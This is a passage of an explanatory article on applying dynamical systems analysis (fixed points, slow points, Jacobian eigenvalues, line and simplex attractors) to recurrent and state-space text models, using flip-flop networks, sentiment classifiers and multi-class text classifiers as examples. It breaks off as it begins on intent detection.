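# Does dynamical systems analysis scale to large recurrent and state-space language models?

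## Fixed points, slow points and four meanings of scale

A recurrent neural network reads a sequence one element at a time and carries a vector of numbers, the hidden state, from each step to the next. Write h_t for the hidden state after step t and x_t for the input at that step. The network is then a single rule, repeated:

h_t = F(h_{t-1}, x_t)

In a language model, the inputs are tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and a readout turns h_t into a prediction of the next token. Training adjusts the parameters of F until the predictions are good, but it does not reveal how F produces them, and the activity of single units rarely does.

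Dynamical systems analysis tries to explain a network through the geometry of its state's motion. It examines where the state comes to rest, which disturbances fade and which persist, and how the state travels between resting places. Since the early 2010s, neuroscientists and machine-learning researchers have explained many small networks this way, typically ones with a few hundred units that perform a single laboratory task. Language models are larger in several ways, and a method that handles one kind of growth can fail on another.

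### The networks

The main families of recurrent model differ in the form of F. *The Forward-Backward Disconnect* (Al Mubasher and Awad, 2026) gives the standard equations for most of them. A simple recurrent network multiplies the old state and the new input by weight matrices, adds the results and applies a squashing function such as tanh to each entry. The long short-term memory network, or LSTM, also carries a second vector, the cell state c, updated by c_t = f_t ⊙ c_{t-1} + i_t ⊙ c̃_t. Here ⊙ multiplies entry by entry, c̃_t is the candidate new content, and the gates f_t and i_t are vectors of numbers between 0 and 1 that the network computes from the current input and the previous hidden state. Where the forget gate f_t is near 1, the old entry of c is kept, and where it is near 0, the old entry is erased. For an LSTM, the state in the formulas below means both vectors together. The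 gated recurrent unit, or GRU, also uses gates to control what it keeps, but has only one state vector and two gates.

State-space models such as S4 and Mamba remove the squashing function from the recurrence, which leaves the linear update h_t = A h_{t-1} + B x_t. S4 uses the same A and B at every step, while Mamba computes them from each token, so Mamba's update is still linear in the state but changes from token to token. A looped language model is a transformer that applies the same block of layers repeatedly before it outputs a token. Each step is one pass through the block, and the input text doesn't change between passes.

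### Searching for fixed points

*Opening the Black Box* (Sussillo and Barak, 2013) introduced the method in its usual form. A nonlinear system is hard to study as a whole because it behaves differently in different regions of its state space. But near a fixed point, a state that the update leaves unchanged, the motion is approximately linear and therefore easy to analyze. So the method finds fixed points and analyzes the system around them.

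It begins by holding the input constant at some value x, which turns the network into a map from states to states. The choice of x depends on the task. If the inputs are brief pulses and the interesting behavior happens between them, x = 0 is natural; if an input stays on as a standing instruction, the search has to include it, because the fixed points may not exist without it. Next comes a numerical search for states that barely move. Sussillo and Barak worked with continuous-time networks and minimized half the squared speed. For a network with N state variables that runs in discrete steps, Maheswaranathan, Williams and colleagues (2019), in *Reverse engineering recurrent networks for sentiment classification reveals line attractor dynamics*, minimized

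q(h) = (1/N) ‖h − F(h, x)‖²

over h, with the weights left alone. The search starts many times over, from states that the network visited while it did its task, since q has many minima and only those near the network's actual paths are of interest. Simply running the network until it settles would be cheaper, but it would find only attractors. It would miss the saddles, which are fixed points that draw the state in along most directions and expel it along a few. Golub and Sussillo (2018), in *FixedPointFinder*, packaged the search as a software toolbox.

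A minimum of q is not always a fixed point. The gradient of q is (2/N)(I − J)ᵀ(h − F(h, x)), where J is the Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives of the next state with respect to the present one. The gradient is zero when h = F(h, x), but it can also be zero while the state is still moving if I − J is singular, which means that J has an eigenvalue of exactly 1. Sussillo and Barak illustrate the continuous-time version with a two-variable system whose two fixed points merge and disappear as a parameter changes. A minimum of speed, called a "ghost", remains where they met and is one kind of slow point. Trajectories still funnel through it and slow down, so it shapes the motion almost as a real fixed point would.

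Researchers choose how small q must be for a point to count as fixed or slow. Sussillo and Barak set a tolerance of 10⁻³⁰ when they wanted true fixed points and accepted anything up to 10⁻⁴ when they wanted slow points. Maheswaranathan and colleagues used 10⁻⁸ and report similar results with other cutoffs. Cutoffs also vary in recent neuroscience papers. *Multiple mechanisms of rhythm switching in recurrent neural networks* (2026) uses 10⁻¹⁰, while *JEDI* (2026) uses 10⁻¹⁵ for a trained network and 10⁻⁹ for a model of recordings from motor cortex. The definitions of q differ by constant factors, so these numbers are not strictly comparable. Whether a cutoff is strict enough also depends on the length of the sequence. With the formula above, q = 10⁻⁸ means that a typical unit moves by 10⁻⁴ per step. If it kept moving in the same direction, it would move by 0.03 over 300 tokens, which is negligible,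 and by 1 over 10,000 tokens, which is half the full range of a tanh unit.

### Reading stability and memory from the Jacobian

Around a fixed point h*, a first-order expansion replaces the network with a linear system for the deviations Δh = h − h* and Δx:

Δh_t ≈ J Δh_{t-1} + J_in Δx_t

where J_in is the matrix of derivatives with respect to the input. Suppose a deviation lies along an eigenvector of J with eigenvalue λ. One step multiplies it by λ and k steps multiply it by λᵏ, so it fades if |λ| < 1 and grows if |λ| > 1. An eigenvalue close to 1 holds it nearly in place, and this is how a network stores something. Complex eigenvalues come in pairs and make the state rotate as it shrinks or grows.

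In the same expansion, an input that arrived k steps ago contributes a sum of terms λᵏ r (ℓᵀ J_in Δx), one for each mode. The left eigenvector ℓ determines how much of the input enters the mode, the eigenvalue λ determines how long that contribution lasts, and the right eigenvector r is the direction in state space along which it lies.

Maheswaranathan and colleagues convert an eigenvalue into a memory span by setting |λ|ᵗ equal to e^(−t/τ), which gives the time constant

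τ = 1 / |ln |λ||

in steps, or in tokens for a text model. For λ = 0.99 the logarithm is −0.01005 and τ is about 99.5 steps. For λ = 0.5 it is −0.693 and τ is about 1.4 steps, so nearly everything in that mode is gone after half a dozen tokens. The formula is steep near 1. Moving λ from 0.99 to 0.995 doubles the time constant to about 199.5, and any estimate of very long memory therefore rests on the third or fourth decimal of an eigenvalue.

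Eigenvalues also describe only long-run behavior. When the eigenvectors of J are far from perpendicular, a deviation can grow for a few steps before it decays, even if every eigenvalue has magnitude well below 1. Hannagan (2026), in *Riding the Fixed-Point Curve*, found this in the Continuous Thought Machine, a recurrent image classifier with 4,096 neurons that takes 50 internal steps per image. At its fixed points, the largest eigenvalue had a median magnitude of 0.15, which suggests that deviations decay very quickly. Yet the median Jacobian stretched some direction by a factor of 3.2 in one step.

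### What the Hartman-Grobman theorem covers

The Hartman-Grobman theorem supports this replacement of a network by its linearization. A fixed point is hyperbolic if its Jacobian is invertible and has no eigenvalue of magnitude 1. In some small neighborhood of such a point, a continuous, invertible change of coordinates turns the nonlinear map into the linear one. Within that neighborhood, an attractor of the linear system is also an attractor of the network, and a saddle of the linear system is a saddle of the network with the same number of unstable directions. The lecture note *Hartman-Grobman Theorem* proves the version of the theorem for discrete steps.

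The Hartman-Grobman theorem gives only a qualitative guarantee. It doesn't specify the size of the neighborhood, and the change of coordinates can badly distort distances. *Differentiability of the conjugacy in the Hartman-Grobman Theorem* (Zhang, Lu and Zhang, 2017) explains that this change of coordinates is generally not smooth, no matter how smooth the original map is. The theorem therefore doesn't limit how far a linearization's predictions can be from the true state at a given distance from the fixed point.

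The theorem also leaves out the case that matters most for memory. To store a continuous quantity without loss, a network needs a line attractor, which is a curve of fixed points, and the eigenvalue along that curve is exactly 1. The theorem doesn't cover slow points either, because they are not fixed points. A researcher can justify linearizing around a slow point by measuring whether the linear term of the expansion exceeds both the leftover speed and the quadratic term over the range of deviations that the network produces. Smith, Linderman and Sussillo (2021), in *Reverse engineering recurrent neural networks with Jacobian switching linear dynamical systems*, acknowledge the gap for non-hyperbolic points and remark that it has not seemed to cause much trouble in practice. That experience comes mostly from small networks on simple tasks, where a wrong answer would have been easy to notice.

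### The 3-bit flip-flop

In the best-known demonstration, Sussillo and Barak trained a 1,000-unit network to store three bits. Each of three input channels is usually silent but occasionally emits a pulse of +1 or −1. Each of three outputs must show the sign of the last pulse on its own channel and ignore the other two. The three bits have 2³ = 8 possible combinations, with three single-bit flips from each, or 24 in total.

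Sussillo and Barak ran the network through all the transitions, picked 600 of the states it passed through, and started a search for minima from each, with the input at zero. The searches ended at 26 distinct fixed points. Eight were attractors, one for each combination of bits, and they sat roughly at the corners of a cube. Two others had four unstable directions and no obvious function. The rest were saddles with one unstable direction and 999 stable ones. A state that started just off one of these saddles moved to one of two neighboring attractors, depending on which side it started.

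That arrangement suggests that a pulse pushes the state out of its corner, a saddle marks the boundary, and the state falls into whichever corner lies on its side. To test this, they took the transition from (−1, −1, −1) to (1, −1, −1) and raised the pulse size in small steps from 0 to 1. As the pulse grew, the trajectory passed closer to the saddle, and beyond a certain size it crossed over and settled in the new corner. This is better evidence than the picture of the cube, because the fixed points were found without input and still explained how the network responded to pulse sizes never used in training. Nobody designed the arrangement, and some pairs of attractors had more than one saddle between them, a redundancy absent from networks built by hand to store eight patterns.

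The same paper applies the method to two more demanding cases. In the first, a 200-unit network produced sine waves at 51 frequencies, each set by a constant input. Its trajectories ran far from any fixed point, but when the search included the input, it found a fixed point inside each oscillation. The rotation rate of the linearized system there closely matched the target frequency. In the second, a 100-unit network that reported the average of the last two pulses had to store two continuous values, which it held on a two-dimensional sheet of slow points. For this network the paper replaces F entirely with a sequence of linear systems, each taken from the nearest slow point. This substitute reproduced the transitions after a pulse with mean squared errors of 0.074 and 0.0067 for the two stored values.

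Networks can solve the same task by different mechanisms, so a clean result on one may not hold for another. In *Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks*, Qian and Pehlevan (2025) trained a network on the flip-flop task in the ordinary way and found the usual cube of attractors and saddles. They then trained more networks while penalizing activity that resembled the first network's. One of these had no fixed point that stabilized any of the eight outputs. Another had a fixed point at every corner, but none of the eight was stable. Both used oscillating activity to perform the task, with slight imperfections, and the second did somewhat better than the ordinary networks when the input was very noisy. Standard training therefore tends to find the cube, but researchers still have to check for it in each new network.

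### Prediction and intervention as tests

A diagram of fixed points can look convincing without explaining much. Two stricter tests are whether the simplified description predicts the full network's behavior, and whether it predicts the effects of changing the network's state, input or weights. Circuit analysis, which attributes a behavior to particular components and has been difficult to apply to large models, has to pass the same tests.

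The first of them holds only roughly, even in small networks. In a sentiment classifier whose fixed points lie along a line, Maheswaranathan and colleagues found that the linearized update missed the next state by about 10 percent, and that these errors accumulated over many steps until the linearized trajectory diverged from the network's. Smith and colleagues found the same problem in a 100-unit GRU trained on a flip-flop task. They also note that finding the fixed points doesn't determine which one to linearize around when the state lies between several. To address both problems, they trained a second network alongside the first to supply an expansion point for every state, and penalized disagreement between the linear description and the real network. The resulting linear description could run through whole trials with less error than the standard linearization made in a single step.

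But the joint training changed the dynamics it was meant to describe. An ordinary GRU had stable corners with saddles between them, whereas the jointly trained one used eight points that were only marginally stable, even when training began from the ordinary GRU's weights. This trade-off may suit a researcher who wants an interpretable network, but joint training is less useful to someone who has to explain an existing language model.

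### Four meanings of scale

Sussillo and Barak used networks with many units but deliberately kept the tasks simple, and they left open whether the technique would help with higher-dimensional problems. Going from their networks to a language model involves four kinds of growth.

The most literal meaning of scale is more state variables. The Jacobian has N² entries, about 17 million for the image classifier that Hannagan studied, and computing all its eigenvalues takes much more computation as N grows. The search for fixed points still worked well at that size. With the image features and the network's internal memory frozen at a given step, repeatedly applying the update converged in 3,055 of 3,072 cases, and 3,456 restarts from random states and from other images' states all reached the same fixed point. This method cannot find saddles, though with only one basin of attraction, a saddle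 would have little to separate.

Theory still gives a reason for caution. Stubenrauch, Keup and colleagues (2023), in *The Distribution of Unstable Fixed Points in Chaotic Neural Networks*, calculated where the fixed points lie in a standard model of a chaotic network. They found that the fixed points and the actual motion occupy separate shells of the state space, so the state never goes near the fixed points. The model has random weights, and training may well prevent this separation, but that has to be checked in each case. Success with more state variables would mean that the fixed points lie near states the network visits, that a description with far fewer than N variables predicts the rest, and that a push along a slow direction lasts as long as its time constant implies while pushes in other directions fade.

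A task can also require the network to remember more items. If each combination of stored bits has its own attractor, three bits need 8 attractors, ten need 1,024 and twenty need more than a million. No one could read a list of a million fixed points, even if a computer could produce it. But the twenty bits are still independent of one another, and a description based on that independence would be short. In this sense, an analysis succeeds if its description grows with the number of stored items rather than the number of combinations. The corresponding intervention is to overwrite one item and check that the others are unchanged.

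Language models are driven more strongly by their input, which threatens the first step of the method because that input is never constant. Each token selects a different map F(·, x) with its own fixed points, and the next token arrives before the state has settled. Hannagan's classifier has a milder form of this problem, since the picture stays the same and only the network's own memory changes the map from step to step. Its fixed point moved at every step and the state followed one step behind, at an average distance of 5.9 from the previous fixed point and 41.4 from the current one. But a strongly contracting network will always land close to the fixed point of the last map applied, and an untrained copy of the network also had attracting fixed points. The computation lies in how the fixed point moves, and locating it at each step records that movement but does not explain it. For a text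 model, a successful analysis would predict the state over a long run of real, changing tokens and measure how much of the motion comes from the recurrence and how much from the tokens. It should also correctly predict the effect of editing the state partway through a text, either whatever words come next or with an account of how the effect depends on them.

The last kind of growth is in stacked layers. Each layer of a deep recurrent model has its own hidden state and receives the output of the layer below as its input, so the input that the method would ideally hold constant changes with the lower layer's state. One can treat all the layers as a single large system, but as long as no higher layer feeds back to a lower one, the joint Jacobian is block-triangular and its eigenvalues are just those of the separate layers put together. The effect of one layer on another is in the off-diagonal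 blocks, which do not change the eigenvalues. A full set of time constants for a 48-layer model could therefore be correct and still leave out most of the computation. This problem did not arise in the flip-flop networks, which had a single recurrent layer. With many layers, the account has to predict both the model's final output and how a change to one layer's state will alter that output after every layer above has processed it.

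## Sentiment classifiers: an LSTM that counts along a line

Sentiment classification differs from the flip-flop task mainly in its input. A review supplies a new word at every step, so the network's state has no time to settle between inputs, and most of the words are irrelevant. The task is otherwise small, since the network only has to output one judgment, positive or negative, at the end. Maheswaranathan and colleagues applied the fixed-point method to this task.

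They trained four architectures: an LSTM, a GRU, a vanilla recurrent network, and the update gate RNN (UGRNN), which has a single gate. They trained each one separately on three datasets: 50,000 movie reviews from IMDB, 500,000 user reviews from Yelp, and the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, which has 11,855 sentences from movie reviews. For each of the twelve combinations, they analyzed the network that did best on a validation set. Their main example is the LSTM trained on Yelp, and the figures below are for that network unless otherwise stated.

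### A line of slow points

Plots of single units over the course of a review look like noise. Principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a cloud of points varies most, showed that two or three directions accounted for about 90 percent of the variance in the LSTM's states across 1,000 test reviews. An untrained LSTM reading the same reviews spread its states over many more directions, so training produced this simpler structure. In the plane of the top two directions, the state starts near the middle and drifts to one end during a positive review and to the other during a negative one. Words like "amazing" and "horrible" push it in opposite directions, and neutral words barely move it.

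That drift resembles motion along a line attractor, which can be tested. If the network has one, its resting states should form a curve that lines up with the readout, and the state should return to the curve quickly and then stay put. Positive and negative words should have opposite effects near any point of the curve, and the recurrence should carry those effects along it.

To check the return to the curve, they started the network from randomly chosen states it had visited and ran it with no input. In every case the speed fell almost to zero within a few steps, and it was often small from the start. The state therefore stays close to resting states even while words keep arriving, which the results on random chaotic networks in the previous section gave reason to doubt. The search for slow points, with the input at zero and q below 10⁻⁸, then found about 500 per network along a one-dimensional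 curve. These points are samples from a continuous line, so their number is not meaningful. Zero is an odd choice of input for a text model, but linearizing around the average word embedding gave the same results, as expected, because that average lay within 0.008 of zero.

Nearly all the eigenvalues at these points belong to modes that decay fast, so only a few modes can carry information from the start of a review to the classification at the end. The slowest mode has a time constant of roughly 1,000 tokens and the next two have time constants of roughly 100, while the average Yelp review is about 175 words long. Over 175 words, a contribution to the slowest mode keeps e^(−0.175), or 84 percent, of its size. In a mode with a time constant of 100 it keeps 17 percent, and in a mode with a time constant of 10 it keeps almost nothing.

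### How a word moves the state

Because the slowest mode's eigenvalue is so close to 1, a word's position in the review hardly affects its contribution to that mode. The contribution to the final state is r₁(ℓ₁ᵀ J_in x), where ℓ₁ and r₁ are the mode's left and right eigenvectors and x is the word's input vector.

The factor in parentheses is a single number. Maheswaranathan and colleagues computed it for 100 positive, 100 negative and 100 neutral words, which they picked by the weights of a separate logistic regression. It was near zero for neutral words and larger, with opposite signs, for positive and negative ones, and this held at slow points all along the line. In effect, the left eigenvector filters the incoming words for sentiment. The right eigenvector sets the direction in which the state then moves, and it overlapped with the direction of the line far more than random vectors did.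 The line in turn points along the readout weights w, so each word changes the network's output by about

s(x) = (wᵀ r₁)(ℓ₁ᵀ J_in x)

If the eigenvectors and J_in change little along the line, the final score is a constant plus the sum of s(x) over all the words. This is a bag-of-words model, which adds up a fixed weight for each word and ignores word order. Maheswaranathan and colleagues likewise conclude that, in nearly all cases, the network mainly counts positive and negative words.

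The other architectures and datasets gave similar results, with some exceptions among the vanilla networks, such as the one trained on Yelp, which had an unstable oscillation. A NeurIPS reviewer of the paper by Maheswaranathan and colleagues pointed out that time constants and linearization errors also vary along the line within a network, and suggested using those differences to learn what affects performance. A single line is enough here because there are only two classes. *Interpretability of the Intent Detection Problem* (2026) recounts that the attractor has more dimensions when there are more classes.

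### Why linearization errors accumulate

Maheswaranathan and colleagues calculated the LSTM's one-step linearization error, about 10 percent, relative to the length of the state vector. This measure is lenient when the state moves slowly, because predicting no movement might also give a small error. Dividing by the distance the state moved in that step would be a stricter test.

The line attractor itself helps to explain why these errors accumulate. Write e_t for the gap between the linearized trajectory and the real one, and δ_t for the new error made at step t. To first order,

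e_t ≈ J e_{t-1} + δ_t

Errors in the fast modes die out within a few words, but errors along the line persist because the eigenvalue that preserves a word's contribution for 1,000 tokens also preserves mistakes. If every step adds an error of the same size and sign along the line, then with a time constant of 1,000 tokens, the total error after 175 words is about 160 times that of a single step. If the errors are independent and random in sign, the total is typically about 12 times that of a single step.

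*A Unifying Framework for Parallelizing Sequential Models with Linear Dynamical Systems* (2025) derives a related bound for algorithms that compute the states of a nonlinear sequence model by solving one linear approximation after another. To first order, the remaining error depends on the gap between the chosen linear operator and the true Jacobian, multiplied by a factor that can become large when the linear system is unstable. These algorithms correct the whole trajectory on every pass and are certain to reach the exact states in at most as many passes as there are time steps, whereas a linearized LSTM that runs on its own gets no corrections.

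When Maheswaranathan and colleagues used the linearized LSTM as a classifier, it did much worse than the original. But a linear model they trained directly on the task came within about 3 percent of the LSTM. Linear dynamics are therefore adequate for most of the task, but the linear system obtained from the Jacobians is too inaccurate to perform it. The line attractor is a good qualitative account of how the LSTM works, but it can't replace the LSTM as a classifier.

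### How much of the accuracy the line explains

If the line attractor amounts to a bag of words, an actual bag-of-words classifier gives an idea of how far it can take a network. The test accuracies were:

| Classifier | Yelp | IMDB | Stanford Sentiment Treebank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bag of words | 93.37% | 88.53% | 79.74% |
| LSTM | 95.05% | 86.93% | 80.09% |
| GRU | 95.84% | 86.86% | 80.25% |
| UGRNN | 95.67% | 87.96% | 77.74% |
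| Vanilla RNN | 92.96% | 87.08% | 78.09% |

On Yelp, the LSTM is 1.68 percentage points more accurate than the bag of words, which means it makes a quarter fewer errors. The line can account for most of the LSTM's correct answers but essentially none of this lead, because the bag of words also counts words.

The bag-of-words model beats all four networks on IMDB, and seven of the twelve networks in the whole table. This weakens the argument that the line attractor is a universal mechanism in an interesting sense. Many of these networks did no better than word counting, so it is not very surprising that an analysis found them counting words.

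Maheswaranathan and colleagues acknowledged the gap and suspected that the gated networks had some further mechanism for phrases such as "not bad". The NeurIPS reviewer wanted to see what the dynamics did with that phrase.

### Negation and emphasis

In *How recurrent networks implement contextual processing in sentiment analysis*, Maheswaranathan and Sussillo (2020) tested this on the GRU trained on Yelp. Shuffling the words in each test review lowered its accuracy by about 4 points, to near the bag-of-words level, so the GRU does use word order.

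The linearization around the line cannot explain how "not" reverses the contribution of "bad". In a linear system the effects of separate inputs add, so "not" can only contribute a fixed amount to the score. A reversal requires the network's response to a word to depend on the state left by an earlier word, which means that J_in in the linearization has to change with the state.

The first experiments used an artificial language with five sentiment words, worth −2 to +2, and two modifiers. One modifier doubled the value of the next word and the other reversed the sign of the next four. A GRU trained to keep a running total developed a line attractor, as expected. The modifiers pushed its state off the line for one step after the doubling word and four after the reversing word. During those steps, sentiment words had altered effects. Linearizing only in the input, around the displaced state,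 predicted these effects well. On average, the predicted change in output was about 92 percent of the true one.

The ordinary linearization around slow points did capture the return to the line. One very fast mode accounted for the doubling word, and an oscillating pair of modes accounted for the reversing word. Removing the relevant modes from the state eliminated the modifier's effect on the word "bad".

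Real reviews come without labels for modifiers, so the authors needed a way to find them. For each of the 10,000 most common words, they started from a state h* on the line, fed in the word to reach a state h_mod, and measured the size of

ΔJ_in = J_in(h_mod) − J_in(h*)

Most words changed J_in very little, but a few changed it a great deal, including "not", "never", "very" and "definitely", and less obvious ones such as "two", "worst" and "poisoning". The quantity wᵀ ΔJ_in x, computed for 100 positive and 100 negative words x, summarizes how a modifier changes the effect of each word. After "the", the values were near zero. After "extremely", positive words became more positive and negative words more negative. After "not", both shifted the other way.

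As in the artificial language, these words push the state off the line, and it returns within 5 to 10 tokens. Two directions perpendicular to the line account for 96.2 percent of the variance among the displaced states. Negations and intensifiers lie on opposite sides of this plane. Displacements fade with a mean time constant of 2.6 tokens along one direction and 4.3 along the other. "Zero" and "five" displace the state only along the faster-fading direction, which is also the one that alters the effect of "stars", as in "zero stars".

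This motion is not visible in the two principal components that clearly show the line, because modifiers are too rare and their effects too brief to add much variance. Keeping only the directions with the most variance would have discarded the mechanism that separates the GRU from a bag of words, and that danger is no smaller in a larger model. The mechanism was found by looking for changes in J_in instead of large movements of the state.

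They then tested the plane by removing the part of the state in the modifier subspace at every step, with the subspace extended to three dimensions for this test. The GRU still added up ordinary sentiment words, but it could no longer handle negation and emphasis, and accuracy fell about as much as it had under shuffling. Removing a random three-dimensional subspace made almost no difference. This result is stronger evidence than any of the diagrams because the intervention separates two functions of the same network.

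The LSTM and UGRNN also process modifiers, and the LSTM's modifier subspace looks much like the GRU's. The vanilla network has no clear modifier subspace, and shuffling does not hurt it. Maheswaranathan and Sussillo suspect this is because it is hard to train, rather than because it cannot represent the mechanism in principle.

### What the modifiers add to accuracy

The changes in J_in turn out to be simple enough to write down:

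J_in(h_mod) ≈ J_in(h*) + Σ_p ((h_mod − h*)ᵀ m_p) A_p

Each m_p is a direction in the modifier subspace and each A_p is a fixed matrix. The further the state lies along m_p, the more A_p contributes to the response to the next word. One term captures 83 percent of the variation in J_in across modifiers, two capture 96 percent and three 98 percent.

Maheswaranathan and Sussillo used this formula to build a classifier without a recurrent network. It starts from a bag of words and adds 400 modifier words. Each modifier's effect decays exponentially, and while it lasts, the words that follow get additional weights. The fuller versions learn these weights separately, three for every word in the vocabulary. They also added special tokens for the beginning and end of a review, for reasons given below. The last column of the table shows how much of the GRU's lead over the bag of words each version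 recovers.

| Classifier on Yelp | Accuracy | Share of the GRU's lead |
|---|---|---|
| Bag of words | 93.57% | 0% |
| Start and end effects only | 94.37% | 35% |
| Modifiers that rescale the ordinary weights | 94.76% | 52% |
| Modifiers with their own weights | 95.40% | 81% |
| Modifiers with their own weights, plus start and end effects | 95.63% | 91% |
| GRU | 95.84% | 100% |

By this estimate, modifiers account for about four fifths of the advantage that the line attractor left unexplained. The estimate is generous because the new classifier has its own trained weights, about six per word in a vocabulary of 90,000, and researchers already knew that adding word pairs to a bag of words improves it. Even with equal accuracy, the classifier and the GRU could get different reviews right. The removal experiment shows that the GRU depends on the modifier subspace, and the classifier's accuracy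 shows that a mechanism of this form is enough to reach nearly the same score.

The start and end effects come from two other features of the dynamics. The GRU's learned initial state lies far from the line, in a region where it acts like the word "extremely", so the opening words of a review count for more. The last words count for more because a sentiment word has a large immediate effect on the output, which takes about 50 tokens to shrink to its lasting value, and the review ends before that happens. Removing the modifier component of the initial state lowered test accuracy by 0.17 points, or 68 reviews. Adding 50 blank tokens to the end of each review lowered it by 0.05 points. That is only 20 reviews, which would mean little on its own, but the same change also caused a drop of 1,000 reviews on the training set.

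The results on IMDB are less clear-cut. The LSTM scores 91.59 percent in the 2020 paper, up from 86.93 percent in the earlier one, and now beats the bag of words, which scores 89.47 percent. Evidently, the LSTM had not scored lower than the bag of words before because of a fixed limit of LSTMs on this dataset. The full modifier classifier scores 90.75 percent, which is better than the GRU, the UGRNN and the vanilla network but recovers only 60 percent of the LSTM's lead over the bag of words.

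### Training a network to stay near its linearization

The modifier analysis repairs the account of what the GRU computes, but it doesn't prevent the accumulation of error over a long review. Smith and colleagues addressed that problem with the jointly trained model described in the previous section, which they call a Jacobian switching linear dynamical system, or JSLDS. It has its own state a_t. At each step, a small "expansion network" E takes the previous state and outputs a point e_t = E(a_{t-1}), and the model then applies the linearization around that point:

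a_t = e_t + J(e_t)(a_{t-1} − e_t) + J_in(e_t)(x_t − x*)

Here x* is a reference input, usually zero. J and J_in are the Jacobians of the recurrent network being trained, so the linear system adds no parameters except those of E. The training loss has four terms. Two measure how well the recurrent network and the linear system each perform the task. A third, ‖e_t − F(e_t, x*)‖², pushes the expansion points toward fixed points, and the last, ‖a_t − h_t‖², pushes the two trajectories together. The fixed-point term has by far the largest weight.

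The trajectory term directly penalizes accumulated error. Because a_t comes from running the linear system from the start of the sequence, an error that persists adds to the loss at every later step, and training can change both networks to reduce that loss.

On the flip-flop task, the JSLDS ran through whole trials with an average error of 3.6 percent. The standard linearization of a normally trained network had an error of 29 percent, even though it restarted from the true state at every step. In a second task, which is closer to sentiment analysis, a 128-unit network received two noisy streams of numbers and a cue, and had to add up only the stream that the cue indicated. The errors there were 0.9 percent for the JSLDS and 38.5 percent for the standard method. The sentiment LSTM's error of 10 percent, by the same measure, is well below the standard method's error on either task.

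Joint training changed the flip-flop network's fixed points, but it left the solution to the cued task mostly unchanged, with one line attractor for each cue. The interference therefore depends on the task. The only way to detect it is to also train an ordinary network and analyze that in the old way, which loses some of the convenience of joint training.

Smith and colleagues did not test the JSLDS on text. Their two artificial tasks lasted 25 steps, about a seventh of the length of an average Yelp review, and the modifier mechanism would be hard for it to capture. "Not" moves the state to a point that is not a fixed point, and J_in there determines how the next word counts. The JSLDS loss, however, penalizes expansion points that are not fixed points. A sentiment network trained with this loss would have to find or create fixed points with a suitable J_in, or it would handle negation badly.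 Smith and colleagues suggest that such a failure could be informative, because they expect the approximation to break down only where switching between linearizations around fixed points describes the network poorly.

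## Text classification with many classes: how the dimension grows

A sentiment classifier with two classes has to track one number, the balance of positive over negative evidence, which it stores along a line. *The geometry of integration in text classification RNNs* (Aitken, Ramasesh and colleagues, 2020) applied the same analysis to recurrent networks with 128 to 512 units, trained on synthetic and natural text with more classes. These networks also added up evidence as they processed the text, and the attractor still had few dimensions. With N mutually exclusive classes, it was a simplex with N − 1 dimensions, which is a triangle for three classes and a tetrahedron for four.

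### Why three classes need two numbers

A classifier turns its scores y₁, …, y_N into probabilities with the softmax function:

p_i = e^(y_i) / Σ_j e^(y_j)

Adding the same constant to every score multiplies the top and bottom of this fraction by the same factor, so the probabilities and the training loss don't change. Training therefore doesn't push the network to store the average score.

In a simple example with three classes, A, B and C, each informative word adds 1 to the score of one class. A text with five words for A, three for B and one for C has scores (5, 3, 1). Subtracting their mean gives (2, 0, −2). A text with scores (4, 2, 0) has the same three numbers after subtraction and gets the same probabilities. These numbers always sum to zero, so they lie in the plane perpendicular to (1, 1, 1), and any two of them determine the third.

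Within that plane, a word for A moves the state by (2/3, −1/3, −1/3), a word for B by (−1/3, 2/3, −1/3), and a word for C by (−1/3, −1/3, 2/3). These steps have equal length and point 120 degrees apart. For texts of at most T words, the state therefore stays within a triangle whose corners correspond to texts in which all T words favor the same class. The same argument for N classes gives a simplex with N − 1 dimensions, which for two classes is the line found in the sentiment networks.

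This argument does not involve recurrence, and networks without recurrence produce the same shape. Alcala, Andreeva and colleagues (2026) recount in *Neural collapse in the orthoplex regime* that classifiers trained until their loss is almost zero map all examples of a class to nearly the same point, and that these points form a regular simplex when the classes are equally common. This is known as neural collapse. A triangle of states is therefore weak evidence about a network's dynamics. The finding that the triangle is an attractor is more informative, because it explains how a recurrent network can hold a mixture of evidence while it processes neutral words.

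### Ratings, labels and word counts

The full N − 1 dimensions appear only if the evidence for each class can vary independently. Star ratings don't meet this condition, since a word common in four-star reviews is usually common in five-star reviews too. For ordered ratings, Aitken and colleagues found a plane even with five classes, for which the simplex would have four dimensions.

A naive Bayes classifier, which treats the words of a text as independent, helps to explain the plane. It gives rating i the score log p(i) + Σ_w n_w log p(w|i), where n_w is the number of times word w occurs. Suppose that the log frequency of each word changes smoothly with the rating:

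log p(w|i) ≈ a_w + b_w i + d_w i²

The a_w terms add the same amount to every score, so they don't affect the probabilities, which depend only on two running totals. The sum of n_w b_w measures praise against complaint, and the sum of n_w d_w measures words typical of middling reviews against words typical of extreme ones. Two totals would also be enough for a ten-star scale.

Some texts can carry several labels, such as a comment expressing more than one emotion. Each label then has its own yes-or-no output, and there is no common level to subtract from the scores. For these tasks, Aitken and colleagues found something like a hypercube, with one dimension per label. As in the flip-flop task, each new label doubles the number of corners but adds only one dimension.

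Latent semantic analysis can predict the geometry from the training text before any network is trained. It puts the number of times each word occurs in each document into a matrix, then uses a singular value decomposition to find the few directions along which the counts vary most. Aitken and colleagues found that the geometry of these word counts matched that of the trained networks. This makes sense if these networks mainly count words, as the sentiment networks did, because the final state is then a linear function of the counts. The match suggests that the geometry depends more on the dataset than on the network. Word counts ignore order, so they couldn't have predicted the modifier subspace that the sentiment networks used for "not".

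Regularization, which penalizes large weights during training, can reduce the dimension below the number expected from the word counts. As Aitken and colleagues increased the regularization, a two-dimensional attractor shrank to a line and then to a point, and a tetrahedron for four classes flattened into a square.

A network can identify the right class with fewer than N − 1 dimensions. Any number of classes fit in a plane as the corners of a polygon, with each class scoring highest in its own direction, but the scores are then no longer independent. With four classes at the corners of a regular tetrahedron, evidence for one class counts equally against the other three, whereas on a square it counts most against the class at the opposite corner. Preserving every relative score therefore requires N − 1 dimensions.

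### Intent detection with seven and sixteen classes

Aitken and colleagues tested natural text with at most four categories, five star ratings or three emotions. *Interpretation of the Intent Detection Problem as Dynamics in a Low-dimensional Space* (Sanchez-Karhunen, Quesada-Moreno and Gutiérrez-Naranjo, 2024) uses SNIPS, a dataset of 14,484 requests to a voice assistant. SNIPS has seven almost equally common classes, so N − 1 is 6. Each class is an intent, such as playing music or rating a book.

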